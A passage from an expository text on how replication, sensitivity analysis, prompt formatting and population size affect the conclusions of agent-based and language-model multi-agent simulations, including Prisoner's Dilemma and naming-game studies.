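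If only one of them switches, it earns 4 points, from itself and three cooperating neighbours. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours and earn 7.4, while the cooperators behind it earn 7. Unless something else nearby changes first, the new cooperator will go back to defecting on its next turn. Defectors do not need to move together in this way, because a defector at a corner of their territory with five cooperating neighbours earns 9.25, and a cooperator can never earn more than 9.

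*Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (Huberman and Glance, 1993) tested what happens without simultaneous updating. Huberman and Glance placed one defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators. Updating all the agents together produced the same intricate, symmetrical pattern that Nowak and May had found. When the agents updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same thing happened from any starting position with at least one defector. Huberman and Glance argued that one-at-a-time updating is more realistic, because no global clock makes animals and people all act at the same moment.

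But asynchronous updating is not obviously realistic either. Grilo and Correia point out in *Network Regularity and the Influence of Asynchronism on the Evolution of Cooperation* that it assumes events are instantaneous, never coincide, and become known to others immediately. Huberman and Glance themselves found that cooperation recovered when agents acted on out-of-date scores, and that longer delays led to more cooperation.

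Grilo and Correia also tested many more settings, running 50 simulations of 10,000 agents for each. On a regular grid where agents always copied their best neighbour, switching to one-at-a-time updating reduced the average share of cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma only from 17.9% to 16.4%. The share fell further, from 59.6% to 49.1%, in the Snowdrift game, where the best response to a defector is to cooperate. But when the researchers rewired 5% of the links at random, one-at-a-time updating raised cooperation in Snowdrift from 59.0% to 62.6%. It also raised cooperation on the regular grid if agents sometimes copied a less successful neighbour. They concluded that one-at-a-time updating harms cooperation only on highly regular networks, and only when agents always copy their best neighbour. Even under those conditions, it raised cooperation in Snowdrift on a grid with four neighbours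 per agent.

Nowak and May's 32% is fragile in other ways. *Robustness and fragility* reports that cooperation disappears if agents stop playing against themselves, or if two defectors earn 0.1 points each instead of nothing. If agents choose at random 5% of the time, only about 3% of them cooperate, and most of those do so by chance. Cooperation also disappears if only about 15% of the agents fall out of step with the rest. Yet when a defector earns 1.3 points from a cooperator instead of 1.85, more than half the agents cooperate even with all four changes in place. Nowak and May were therefore right that a grid can sustain cooperation, but their most famous figure is unusually sensitive to small changes in the model.

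These grids held thousands of agents, many more than most experiments with language models use, so a large population does not prevent artefacts of this kind. Experiments with language-model agents often proceed in rounds too. If the agents in the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues had acted one after another and seen up-to-date traffic, they might not have crowded onto the same server. Anyone applying the result to a real data centre needs to know how agents' decisions are timed there.

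### Rebuilding the ethnocentrism model

Axelrod and Ross Hammond later built a model of ethnocentrism, defined here as helping only members of one's own group. In *Making Models Match*, Wilensky and Rand (2007) describe their attempt to replicate it.

The model is a 50-by-50 grid on which each agent has one of four colours. An agent has one rule for its own colour and another for the rest, and each rule is either to help or not to help. At each step, an immigrant with random traits first arrives in an empty cell. Each agent's chance of reproducing is then set to 12%, and neighbours interact. Giving help lowers an agent's chance by one percentage point, and receiving help raises it by three. Next, agents reproduce into empty neighbouring cells, and finally each agent has a 10% chance of dying. Over the last 100 steps of a 2,000-step run, an average of 76% of Axelrod and Hammond's agents were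 ethnocentric, meaning that they helped only their own colour.

Wilensky wrote the first version of the rebuild while listening to Axelrod present the model at a conference in 2003. It looked right, but a proper comparison over ten runs showed that it had too few ethnocentric agents and too much cooperation.

| Average over ten runs | Original | First rebuild | After correcting the counts | Final rebuild |
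|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric agents | 76.3% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 74.7% |
| Acts of cooperation | 74.2% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.5% | 88.1% | 87.0% | 88.7% |

Rand first suspected that the mismatch came from how the agents interacted. In the rebuild, two neighbours helped each other at the same time, while in the original each agent took its turn separately. Changing this made no difference to the results, and the researchers then proved that it could not, because the gains and losses add up to the same total in any order.

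Wilensky and Rand next checked whether the comparison itself was at fault. A graduate student had added code to the rebuild to measure the outcomes, and had assumed that a variable called "cc-count" was the number of times agents cooperated with each other, when it was actually the number of agents that helped everyone. Fixing this mistake made the match slightly worse. Wilensky and Rand report that the third measure in the table also stopped matching at this point, but this looks like an error. They give a t-value of 6.0, where a t-value compares the difference between two averages with the variation between runs. Their own averages and standard deviations give a t-value of 1.6, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

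Two differences in timing mattered more. The rebuild ran the stages in the order immigration, reproduction, death, interaction. Newcomers therefore had to reproduce before anyone could help them, which led to fewer births and a smaller population. This gave chance more influence, so the results varied more from run to run. Putting interaction back before reproduction helped, but not enough. Hammond then noticed that the original shuffled the agents before reproduction at every step, while the rebuild always went through them in the same order, so the agents at the front always got first pick of the empty cells.

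With both problems fixed, the rebuild's share of ethnocentric agents matched the original's to within chance variation, but its cooperation was still measurably higher. Wilensky and Rand accepted this difference because Axelrod and Hammond's main claim was about ethnocentrism.

The published description gives the order of the four stages and specifies that agents reproduce in random order, but Wilensky had been working from a talk. The description doesn't specify whether the program draws a new random order at every step, and Wilensky and Rand list this as unclear. The talk had also left it unclear when an agent's chance of reproducing returned to 12%, which Wilensky and Axelrod sorted out by email. Gaps like these are hard for a model's author to notice, because the author already knows the missing details.

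### What counts as a match

In 1996, Robert Axtell and colleagues distinguished three standards for judging whether two models match. *Numerical identity* means the models produce exactly the same numbers. *Distributional equivalence* means their results are statistically indistinguishable over many runs. *Relational alignment*, the weakest standard, requires only that the same change has the same kind of effect in both models, such as longer memories leading to faster agreement.

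Wilensky and Rand aimed for distributional equivalence on the three measures in the table and reached it on two. Even those two results are imprecise, because there were only ten runs of each model. The true share of ethnocentric agents could be anywhere from about two percentage points higher in the rebuild than in the original to five points lower. The test only looks for a detectable difference, so it is easier to pass with few runs.

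Relational alignment may be enough for a claim about causes, because such a claim is about whether changing one thing changes another. It is not enough for a claim about how often something happens, because two models could respond to every change in the same direction and still have very different failure rates.

Wilensky and Rand list six ways a replication can differ from the original, ordered from least to most likely to change the results.

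| Dimension | What changes | What a different result might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The same person writes the program again later | The description is too vague even for its own author |
| Hardware | The program runs on another machine | Tiny changes in the order of events affect the outcome |
| Language | The replicator uses another programming language | The result depends on details such as how the language rounds decimals |
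| Toolkit | The replicator uses another library of modelling tools | One of the toolkits has a hidden effect |
| Algorithms | The program carries out a step in another way, such as updating agents in a different order | An apparently arbitrary choice matters |
| Authors | Somebody else builds the model | The original authors knew something that they did not write down |

The ethnocentrism rebuild differed in all six. Wilensky and Rand advise replicators to work from the published description before looking at the original code. Someone who reads the code too early may copy its hidden assumptions without noticing.

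A replication needs to do more than match the original results. Galan and Izquierdo reproduced Axelrod's results over 100 generations, and Huberman and Glance reproduced Nowak and May's pattern. Both teams found problems only when they changed something that should not have mattered. Searching for such sensitivities systematically requires its own methods.

### When the agent is a hosted language model

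All of these rebuilds were possible because a hand-written agent consists entirely of rules that somebody else can write down again. This is not true of a language model. A replicator can rewrite the program that pairs the agents, stores their memories and assembles their prompts, but if the agents run on a model hosted by a company, the replicator has to use the company's copy. The company may later update the model, change the filters around it or withdraw it, so time, which Wilensky and Rand considered the least worrying of the six dimensions, becomes one of the most worrying.

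Shen and colleagues ran their consulting experiment with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and the teams' ethical shortfall almost disappeared with Opus 4.5. If they had tested only Opus 4.1 and it had since become unavailable, a researcher repeating the experiment with Opus 4.5 could not tell whether the newer model behaved better or the original experiment contained a mistake.

Some checks are still possible after a language model is no longer available. If the original researchers kept every prompt and reply, a replicator can feed the recorded replies into a rebuilt program and see whether it produces the same prompts. The first prompt that differs will point to a difference between the programs, such as the order of events, which caused so much trouble in the ethnocentrism model. Other researchers can also recount the outcomes from the records to catch mistakes like the misread "cc-count".

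But recorded replies do not show what the model would have done in other situations. Researchers could not use them to run the experiment for longer or change the payoffs, which is how Galan and Izquierdo found the problems with Axelrod's result. A surrogate fitted before the model disappeared would allow such tests, but they would be only as reliable as its imitation of the model. It is safer to include at least one model that researchers can download and keep, such as the versions of Llama in the letter game.

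Once a hosted model is gone, a replicator can usually hope for no more than relational alignment with other models, but this can still be valuable. If telling agents that a server may have recovered reduces missed deadlines in one model after another, the explanation probably does not depend on a quirk of the model that Ezaki and colleagues used. A failure rate, however, applies only to a particular version of a particular model, so someone has to measure it again when a company replaces the model behind its agents.

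## How much do results depend on design choices?

The researchers who rebuilt Axelrod's model and Nowak and May's had to guess which details to change. *Sensitivity analysis* is more systematic. Researchers vary many features of a model and measure how much each one changes the results. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this from *uncertainty analysis*, which measures only how widely the results spread. For example, uncertainty analysis might show that a simulated market fails in anywhere from 2% to 40% of runs, depending on the settings, and sensitivity analysis might show that memory length accounts for most of that spread.

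### The procedure

Suppose a researcher is simulating the thousand purchasing agents and wants to know what makes them settle on the worse of the two message formats. The researcher first chooses a numerical outcome, such as the share of agents using the worse format after 100 rounds. They then list the inputs that might affect it, with a plausible range for each, such as memories of 1 to 20 meetings. They draw many random combinations of values from these ranges, run the simulation with several seeds for each combination, and average the outcome across seeds. Finally, they calculate how much of the variance in these averages comes from each input.

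The answer depends on the range of values tested for each design choice, as well as on the model. If the outcome is the sum of two independent inputs with equally wide ranges, each accounts for half the variance in the outcome. Doubling the width of one range quadruples that input's variance and raises its share to 80%, even though the model hasn't changed. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to adjust the ranges until the results look acceptable.

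Many design choices concern a model's rules rather than its numerical parameters, and Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, argue that researchers should vary both. They did this with the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of organisations in which decision-makers, problems and solutions wander around a grid until the right ones meet. The most influential element was not a numerical parameter, so varying only the parameters would have missed it. Few modellers are this thorough. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a survey of two journals in which 88% of the 2009 papers and 76% of the 2010 papers had no serious sensitivity analysis.

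### One input at a time, or all together

The simplest method is to change one input at a time, returning to the baseline before each new change. This makes the results easy to interpret, but it covers very few combinations. With eight on/off inputs, it tries only nine of the 256 possible combinations. Saltelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cube whose sides are the input ranges and whose centre is the baseline. Changing one input at a time never leads outside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills about half of a three-dimensional cube, but only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one.

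*Global* methods vary all the inputs together. The most common ones give each input two scores. If Y is the outcome and X<sub>i</sub> is one of the inputs, the *first-order index* is

S<sub>i</sub> = Var(E[Y | X<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(Y).

Here E[Y | X<sub>i</sub>] is the average outcome for a given value of X<sub>i</sub>, taken over all values of the other inputs. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we could fix X<sub>i</sub>. The *total index*, which *SSRCA* (2025) applies to agent-based models, also includes the input's interactions with others:

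T<sub>i</sub> = E[Var(Y | X<sub>~i</sub>)] / Var(Y),

where X<sub>~i</sub> stands for every input except X<sub>i</sub>. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we fixed everything else.

The two can give completely different answers. Suppose the purchasing agents trade with selling agents, and each side has a 50% chance of having upgraded to a new message format. Orders fail when exactly one side has upgraded.

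| Buyers | Sellers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old format | Old format | Orders succeed |
| New format | Old format | Orders fail |
| Old format | New format | Orders fail |
| New format | New format | Orders succeed |

Let Y be 1 if orders fail and 0 if they succeed. Two of the four equally likely cases are failures, so Y has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. The chance of failure is 1/2 whether or not the buyers have upgraded, so the buyers' first-order index is 0. But once we fix the sellers' format, the buyers' format determines whether orders fail. The remaining variance is still the full 1/4, so the buyers' total index is 1. The sellers' indices are the same. A researcher who calculated only first-order indices would conclude that neither upgrade matters, although the two together determine whether orders fail.

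Changing one input at a time would work better here, but still not well. A researcher who started with the old format on both sides would find that either upgrade alone breaks the system, but not that making both upgrades repairs it. The method does worse when a collective fails only if two safeguards are both off, because a researcher who starts with both on and switches off one at a time will never see a failure. If each safeguard is off half the time, independently of the other, global analysis gives each a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3.

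### What a full analysis costs

The usual way to estimate both indices begins with two random lists of, say, 1,000 settings each. For each input, the researcher copies the first list and replaces that input's values with those from the second. Each setting in the first list differs from its copy in only that input, so the differences between their outcomes give the input's total index. The copy shares only that input's values with the second list, so comparing those two gives the first-order index. According to the documentation for SALib, a software library for sensitivity analysis, the total number of settings is the length of one list times the number of inputs plus two. With eight inputs, that is 1,000 × (8 + 2), or 10,000 settings. Running each with 30 seeds takes 300,000 runs.

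Multiple seeds are necessary because two settings can produce different outcomes by chance, which inflates every input's total index. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) describes a global method that wrongly attributed a model's randomness to its inputs. Averaging over 30 seeds reduces the variance due to chance to a thirtieth.

If a hand-written model takes a tenth of a second per run, 300,000 runs take a little over eight hours. With 17 language-model agents and 1,700 calls per run, the same analysis would need 510 million calls.

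A researcher can reduce the computation needed by limiting each of the eight inputs to two values. Running all 256 combinations with 30 seeds each takes 7,680 runs and covers every interaction between those values. Replacing the language model with a surrogate also reduces computation, but a surrogate fitted to a single prompt cannot show what would happen with another.

The choice of sensitivity analysis method also depends on the model's purpose. *One size does not fit all* argues that simple methods may be enough for abstract, exploratory models. *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?* (ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg, 2016) compared several methods on a simulation of agents harvesting a renewable resource and found that none gave a complete picture. It recommends starting with an extended one-at-a-time method because this helps uncover the model's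 mechanisms. That is reasonable advice for understanding a model, but it provides little assurance that no dangerous combination of parameter values exists.

### Why the output is hard to analyse

Even with enough computing power, results are easy to misread. Lee, Filatova and colleagues (2015), in *The Complexities of Agent-Based Modeling Output Analysis*, found that modellers often choose the number of runs for convenience, and that 100 or fewer is common. One remedy is to keep adding runs until the standard deviation divided by the mean stops changing. In their example, this ratio falls from 0.42 after 10 runs to 0.28 after 500 and 0.21 after 1,000, where it stays, so 1,000 runs are enough. But they warn that the method works badly when the mean is close to zero, as it usually is for rare accidents. For an accident that happens in 1% of runs, the ratio is about 10, and small errors in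 the estimated rate change it a lot.

Researchers who want to compare two conditions can instead calculate how many runs they need to detect a difference of a given size. The standard formula gives 64 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With 30 runs per condition, the chance is about 50%. Skewed output can require more runs. For one strongly skewed distribution, Lee and colleagues put the requirement at 78 runs for a test that compares ranks instead of averages.

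A more serious problem arises when runs end in very different ways. In the ten-agent letter game, the average share of agents choosing A is 50%, yet every run ends with either all or none of them choosing it. Suppose half the agents in a collective fail in every run when they keep private notes, but when they share a message board, all of them fail in half the runs and none fail in the rest. The average failure rate is 50% in both cases, so an analysis of averages gives the message board a sensitivity index of 0, even though the board creates a risk that every agent fails at once.

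The researcher could detect the message board's effect by using a different outcome, such as the share of runs in which more than 90% of agents fail. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) describes a separate sensitivity analysis of the variation between runs. *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) does not average over the randomness before calculating the indices. Calculating them separately for each seed would also reveal the effect.

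The influence of an input can also change during a run. Lee and colleagues ran Schelling's segregation model 1,280 times and measured how often agents moved. Early on, the number of agents explained most of the variance, but the agents' tolerance of neighbours of the other colour became more important later. After 100 steps, interactions between inputs accounted for almost 30% of the variance, and changing one input at a time would have missed them.

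### One persona in three layouts

In experiments with language models, the design choices include every word of the prompt and its formatting. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested the effects of such choices with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other got nothing.

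Each prompt included a *persona*, a short description of a character for the model to adopt. Here the character was a competitive player who wanted to maximize its long-term payoff and looked for patterns to exploit in its opponent's behaviour. The researchers wrote the persona as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. They ran 30 games per layout, each between two copies of the same model with the same persona.

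Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek V3.2 might have concluded that the layout barely affected cooperation.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended their experiment a few months later in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. They report that GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell from 98.2% with prose to 23.0% with the bulleted list. The layout whose results stood out from the rest also varied by model.

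| Model | Change in cooperation, prose to list | Change in cooperation, prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

The three versions are not worded identically, but for GPT-5.2, at least, the phrases shared by the list and the table cannot alone explain the drop in cooperation. The model cooperated 97% of the time with the table, which shares most of its phrases with the list.

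GPT-5.2's average of 23% probably also combines two kinds of game, with a minority of pairs cooperating most of the time and the rest hardly at all. The 95% confidence interval for the 75-point drop runs from 62 to 88 points, which implies that the drop varied between matched games with a standard deviation of about 35 points. Most of this variation must come from the games with the list, because the prose players almost always cooperated. A standard deviation of 35 points is close to the maximum of 42 for cooperation rates that average 23%, which would occur only if the players in each game either always or never cooperated.

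The choice between prose and the table also matters for GPT-5.2, despite the tiny difference above. In the first study, the models also played against simple programs, including one that always cooperates. Against that program, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with prose. This is the largest difference possible, because a player facing constant cooperation earns 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. GPT-5.2 must have defected in practically every round with the table and in practically none with prose. An experiment that only paired copies of the same agent would have missed this.

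Ye and colleagues also ask whether interaction makes sensitivity worse. For GPT-5.2, switching from prose to the list changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programs and by 75 points against a copy of itself. They call this amplification, and found it in Claude and Gemini too, but not in DeepSeek's model. However, the prompts described the programs as following a fixed policy and the copy as another model with the same kind of prompt. This difference in wording could have caused part of the amplification by itself. A fairer test would describe the opponent the same way in both kinds of game.

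### A simulated social network

In the team's other case study, 100 agents discuss AI regulation on a social network for 15 rounds. Each agent has a fixed opinion, sees recent posts from its neighbours, and can post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers measured the share of reposts and replies that went to agents on the same side. They also calculated *assortativity*, which compares this share with the share expected from random mixing. It is 0 for random mixing and 1 if agents interact only with their own side.

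In their first study, Ye and colleagues varied how many like-minded neighbours GPT-5.2 agents had at the start. From the least to the most like-minded network, assortativity rose from 0.142 to 0.247 and then 0.287, while the same-side share went from 46.2% to 54.2% and then 53.8%. They interpret crossing 50% as a shift towards an echo chamber, but 50% has no special meaning when the agents fall into three camps (for, against and neutral). If both measures use these camps, the figures imply that random mixing would have produced a same-side share of about 37% in the first network. Agents in all three networks therefore favoured their own side.

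Next, the researchers changed which agents had the most connections. The same-side share was 69.0% when opponents of regulation were the most connected and 75.9% when supporters were. These networks started with the same range of like-mindedness as the middle network above, where the share was 54.2%. Something else must have differed between the two experiments, and its effect of about 15 points was larger than that of either deliberate change.

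The two studies also produced conflicting results about smaller design choices. In the first, showing agents up to ten posts instead of five raised assortativity by 0.030, while making them active more often had no significant effect. In the second, which used the same model and the same settings for these inputs, the number of posts had no detectable effect (0.001, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.021), but more frequent activity raised assortativity by 0.068. The second study used matched seeds and stricter tests, but stricter tests alone cannot explain the reversal, because the second study's confidence interval excludes the first study's estimate. These conflicting results suggest that sensitivity analyses need replication as much as other experiments do.

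The layout of the agents' profiles also mattered. With GPT-5.2, switching from a bulleted profile to prose lowered assortativity by 0.194 in the second study, which is more than the difference between the least and most like-minded starting networks in the first. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same switch changed it by only 0.002. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, but the layout changed whom they answered. A test that recorded only whether they posted, replied or stayed silent would have found almost no difference.

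### Changes of substance and changes of wording

Agents with like-minded neighbours unsurprisingly have more like-minded conversations. The starting network is part of the system being simulated, so we can use its influence to learn when to expect an echo chamber. The layout of a profile, however, should not matter to a claim about how networks shape conversation. Ye and colleagues organise their checklist for auditing simulations around this distinction between changes to the simulated system and changes to how the prompt presents it.

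It is hard to change a prompt's wording without changing its substance. One prompt for the Prisoner's Dilemma described defecting as "riskier" than cooperating, which was misleading because a defector always earns at least 1 point, while a cooperator can earn nothing. Translation causes similar problems. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that cooperation varied with the language of the prompt. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the agents' goal differently, so the study does not attribute the differences to language alone.

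Some changes of wording seem harmless. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" and found no credible effect on how close the players came to an efficient outcome. The researchers then used a single prompt for the rest of their analysis. Their test justifies ignoring that change, but not a change of layout or a rewritten persona.

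Results can also be stable because the agent does not respond to the condition being studied. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the Qwen model always cooperated, whether its partner stayed the same or changed. Such an agent would pass almost any test of sensitivity to wording, but an experiment with it could not show how lasting relationships affect cooperation.

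### Is the sensitivity real?

Ye and colleagues focus mainly on simulations of people. Describing a person in bullet points does not make that person ruthless, so in that setting the effect is clearly an artefact. This is less clear for simulations of AI agents, because deployed agents also receive written instructions, often with bullets and tables. If putting instructions in a list makes GPT-5.2 agents defect in a simulation, it may also make a company's deployed agents defect, in which case the effect is a real hazard.

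This objection is largely right, but it narrows what the experiment supports. The experiment provides good support for the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate with each other in this game when given this prose persona, but it is false that they cooperate in general. The effect may also occur only in a bare ten-round game with a persona a few lines long. The layout of a few lines might make no difference to a deployed agent with pages of instructions, tools and a real task.

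A two-stage experiment could distinguish these possibilities. In the first stage, 20 people would independently write the persona, and the researchers would format each version as both prose and bullets without changing the words. Playing 30 games with each of the 40 prompts would require 1,200 games, or 24,000 calls to the model. If bullets reduced cooperation in nearly all 20 versions, the model would have a general tendency to respond to layout in this game. If they did so in only a few, the effect would depend on the particular text. The number of versions matters more than the number of games, because 30 games with one bulleted list reveal very little about lists in general.

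In the second stage, the researchers would make the same change in a copy of the system the company runs, with its real prompts, tools and tasks. They would randomly assign the layouts to whole populations of agents and compare how often the agents cooperate. If the shift appeared there too, it would be a real property of those agents in that system. If a large enough test did not find it, the shift would be an artefact of the simulation for that system.

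A company that writes all its agents' instructions could test the exact prompt it plans to use, and repeat the test whenever it edits the prompt. This is not possible for a marketplace where thousands of customers write instructions for their own agents, so researchers would need to test a representative sample of those instructions in mixed groups of agents. Testing each kind of agent only among its own copies would not reveal how the mixture behaves. For example, GPT-5.2 agents with the table persona cooperated with their own copies but exploited a partner that always cooperated.

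## When does behaviour change as the population grows?

Most safety simulations are meant to help us understand populations larger than the ones simulated, so the number of agents matters more than most design choices. Some results from small groups are *finite-size effects*. These occur because the population is small, and they weaken or disappear as it grows. Other effects get stronger with size, and a few appear only above a certain number of agents.

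### Luck in small groups, bias in large ones

If N agents share a server and each independently sends a request with probability 1/2, the average share of agents that send one is half, whatever N is. The share varies less as N grows, because its standard deviation is 0.5/√N, which is about 16 percentage points for 10 agents, 5 for 100 and 1.6 for 1,000.

If the server can handle requests from 60% of the agents, ten agents will overload it 17% of the time, 100 agents about 2% of the time, and 1,000 agents practically never. If it can handle only 40%, ten agents will overload it 62% of the time, 100 agents 97% of the time, and 1,000 agents practically always. The agents behave identically in both cases. A ten-agent experiment would overstate the danger of overload in a larger population at the higher capacity and understate it at the lower one.

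This calculation assumes that the agents are independent. If their choices have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect means that the population fluctuates at least as much as a group of ten independent agents, however large it is. A million agents running the same model and reading the same news could therefore be as unpredictable as a small group.

When agents copy each other, even a slight bias can build up. The *Moran process*, a model from population genetics, is a simple example. Each of N agents holds option A or B. At each step, the program picks one agent to copy and gives its option to another agent picked at random. An agent with option A is r times as likely to be copied as an agent with option B. The process ends when all agents hold the same option.

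Whenever the number of agents with A changes, it is r times as likely to rise as to fall. If A starts with half the population, it must gain N/2 agents to win and lose N/2 to die out, and its probability of winning is

1 / (1 + r<sup>−N/2</sup>).

| Advantage of option A | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (r = 1.01) | 51% | 62% | 99% |
| 5% (r = 1.05) | 56% | 92% | nearly 100% |
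| 20% (r = 1.2) | 71% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With ten agents and an advantage of 5%, the results look like coin tosses, and a researcher would need about 530 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. With 100 agents, ten runs would be enough. Adding runs is usually better than adding agents, but here the larger population amplifies the bias the researcher is trying to measure.

The table also shows that how many agents count as large depends on the size of the advantage. For A to win 95% of the time, the population needs about 120 agents if the advantage is 5%, and about 590 if it is 1%.

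### The naming game at different sizes

The advantage r stays constant in the Moran process, but a language model's preference can change with its recent input. Flint, Aiello and colleagues examined the consequences of this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, published as a preprint in October 2025 and in a journal in August 2026. They used a version of the letter game with two words instead of ten letters. Researchers call this kind of game a *naming game*.

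As in the original game, agents met in random pairs, remembered five meetings and earned points for matching. The researchers used 11 pairs of words with social meanings, such as "her" and "his", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which they call Qwen.

They then replaced each model with a surrogate, a larger version of the table described for the ten-agent game. Each of the two agents in a meeting can choose either word, so a meeting can go four ways, and a memory of up to five meetings has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each word in each state. With this table, they could simulate anywhere from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's account for City St George's, University of London.

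This surrogate leaves out less than most, because an agent's memory is almost the only part of the prompt that varies. To check the table directly, the researchers collected 1,000 live replies for each of 64 states from Phi-4 with a memory of three meetings. The replies differed significantly from the table in four states, which is about what chance alone would produce. The 2025 preprint also compares whole populations run with the live model and with the table. The results are close, but the comparison covers only three of the 44 combinations of model and word pair.

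GPT-4o agents with empty memories showed no preference between "White" and "African", but populations of these agents favoured "African", and larger populations did so more often. "African" won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

The Moran process would have predicted the direction of this trend but not its speed. In that model, making the population ten times larger raises the odds to the tenth power, so odds of 72 to 28 with ten agents would become about 12,600 to 1 with 100 agents. "White" still won about one run in 53. Extrapolating from ten agents with this formula would have underestimated the probability of a "White" win by a factor of more than 200.

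For every model and word pair, one word won more often as the population grew, until it won every run that reached agreement. This took two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

In one case, group size changed which word the group favoured. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favour "gay", so an experiment with five agents would not have shown the reversal.

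Flint and colleagues attribute the effect of population size to how groups reach agreement. In a small group, a word with an early lead soon fills most of the agents' memories, so the outcome mainly reflects their first choices. In a larger group, early leads are too small to have this effect, so agents keep meeting with mixed memories, and the outcome depends on how the model responds to them. A model can favour one word when its memory is empty and the other when its memory is mixed, so a group can agree on a word that its members initially disfavoured.

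### What an infinite population would do

The researchers also calculated what would happen in an infinitely large population. *Mean-field theory* makes this possible by ignoring random fluctuations and letting each agent respond to population averages. Let x<sub>k</sub> be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let P<sub>k</sub>(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The share then changes according to

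dx<sub>k</sub>/dt = −x<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>i</sub> x<sub>j</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(i, j).

The first term represents agents leaving state k after a meeting. The second adds up all the meetings that put an agent into state k, weighted by how common they are. Each of the 1,365 states has one such equation. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting shares always lead to the same outcome.

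At a *fixed point*, agents enter each state as fast as they leave it, so the shares stop changing. Full agreement on either word is a fixed point if agents that have seen only one word always repeat it. A fixed point is *stable* if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, such as a few agents using the other word, and *unstable* if the disturbance grows.

For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement on the favoured word was stable, and for some of these, agreement on the other word was stable too. When both are stable, the starting point determines which word the population settles on. According to the preprint, this is the case for GPT-4o with "White" and "African". A large population that starts with empty memories will settle on "African", but one that already agreed on "White" could keep using it. The finding that large populations always choose the same word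 therefore applies only to populations that start with empty memories.

*Indirect tipping* (2026) extends the equation to populations in which some agents stubbornly promote a new convention. The number of stubborn agents needed to overturn the old convention depends on which word is already in use. In small populations, this number can also vary a lot between runs, but it varies less as N grows. A few runs with small populations could therefore give a misleading estimate of how many stubborn agents it takes to change the convention in a large one.

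The theory also explains why some large populations never agreed. Small Llama populations settled on either "less" or "more", but large ones kept using both. Agreement on either word is unstable, so large populations move away from it, though small ones can still reach it by chance. Large Llama populations also had trouble agreeing on "old" or "young". With Qwen and the words "husband" and "wife", by contrast, a few small populations failed to agree, while large ones reliably did.

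These results come from populations in which all the agents ran on the same model, any agent could meet any other, and the words referred to nothing. The bias is a mismatch between what individual agents prefer and what the group chooses, and this mismatch need not conflict with human values. The general pattern held under different payoffs, memory lengths and levels of randomness in the models' replies. In a version where agents also exchanged short messages, bias again grew with population size, but it has not yet been established whether reversals occur there too.

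### When every agent sees all the others

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found that large groups of AI agents can lose the ability to agree. Each agent holds one of two meaningless opinions, and the group starts evenly split. At each step, one random agent sees a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses again. The agents have no memory and get no reward for agreeing.

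With 50 agents and about ten choices each, groups running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For nearly every model, a single formula described the agents' choices well. If m is the share of agents holding opinion A minus the share holding B, an agent chooses A with probability

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)].

The number β, which the researchers call the *majority force*, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0, they choose between the two options at random, with equal probability. At β = 2, an agent that sees a 60–40 split in favour of A chooses A 69% of the time. If β is below 1, any majority tends to shrink, and the group hovers around an even split.

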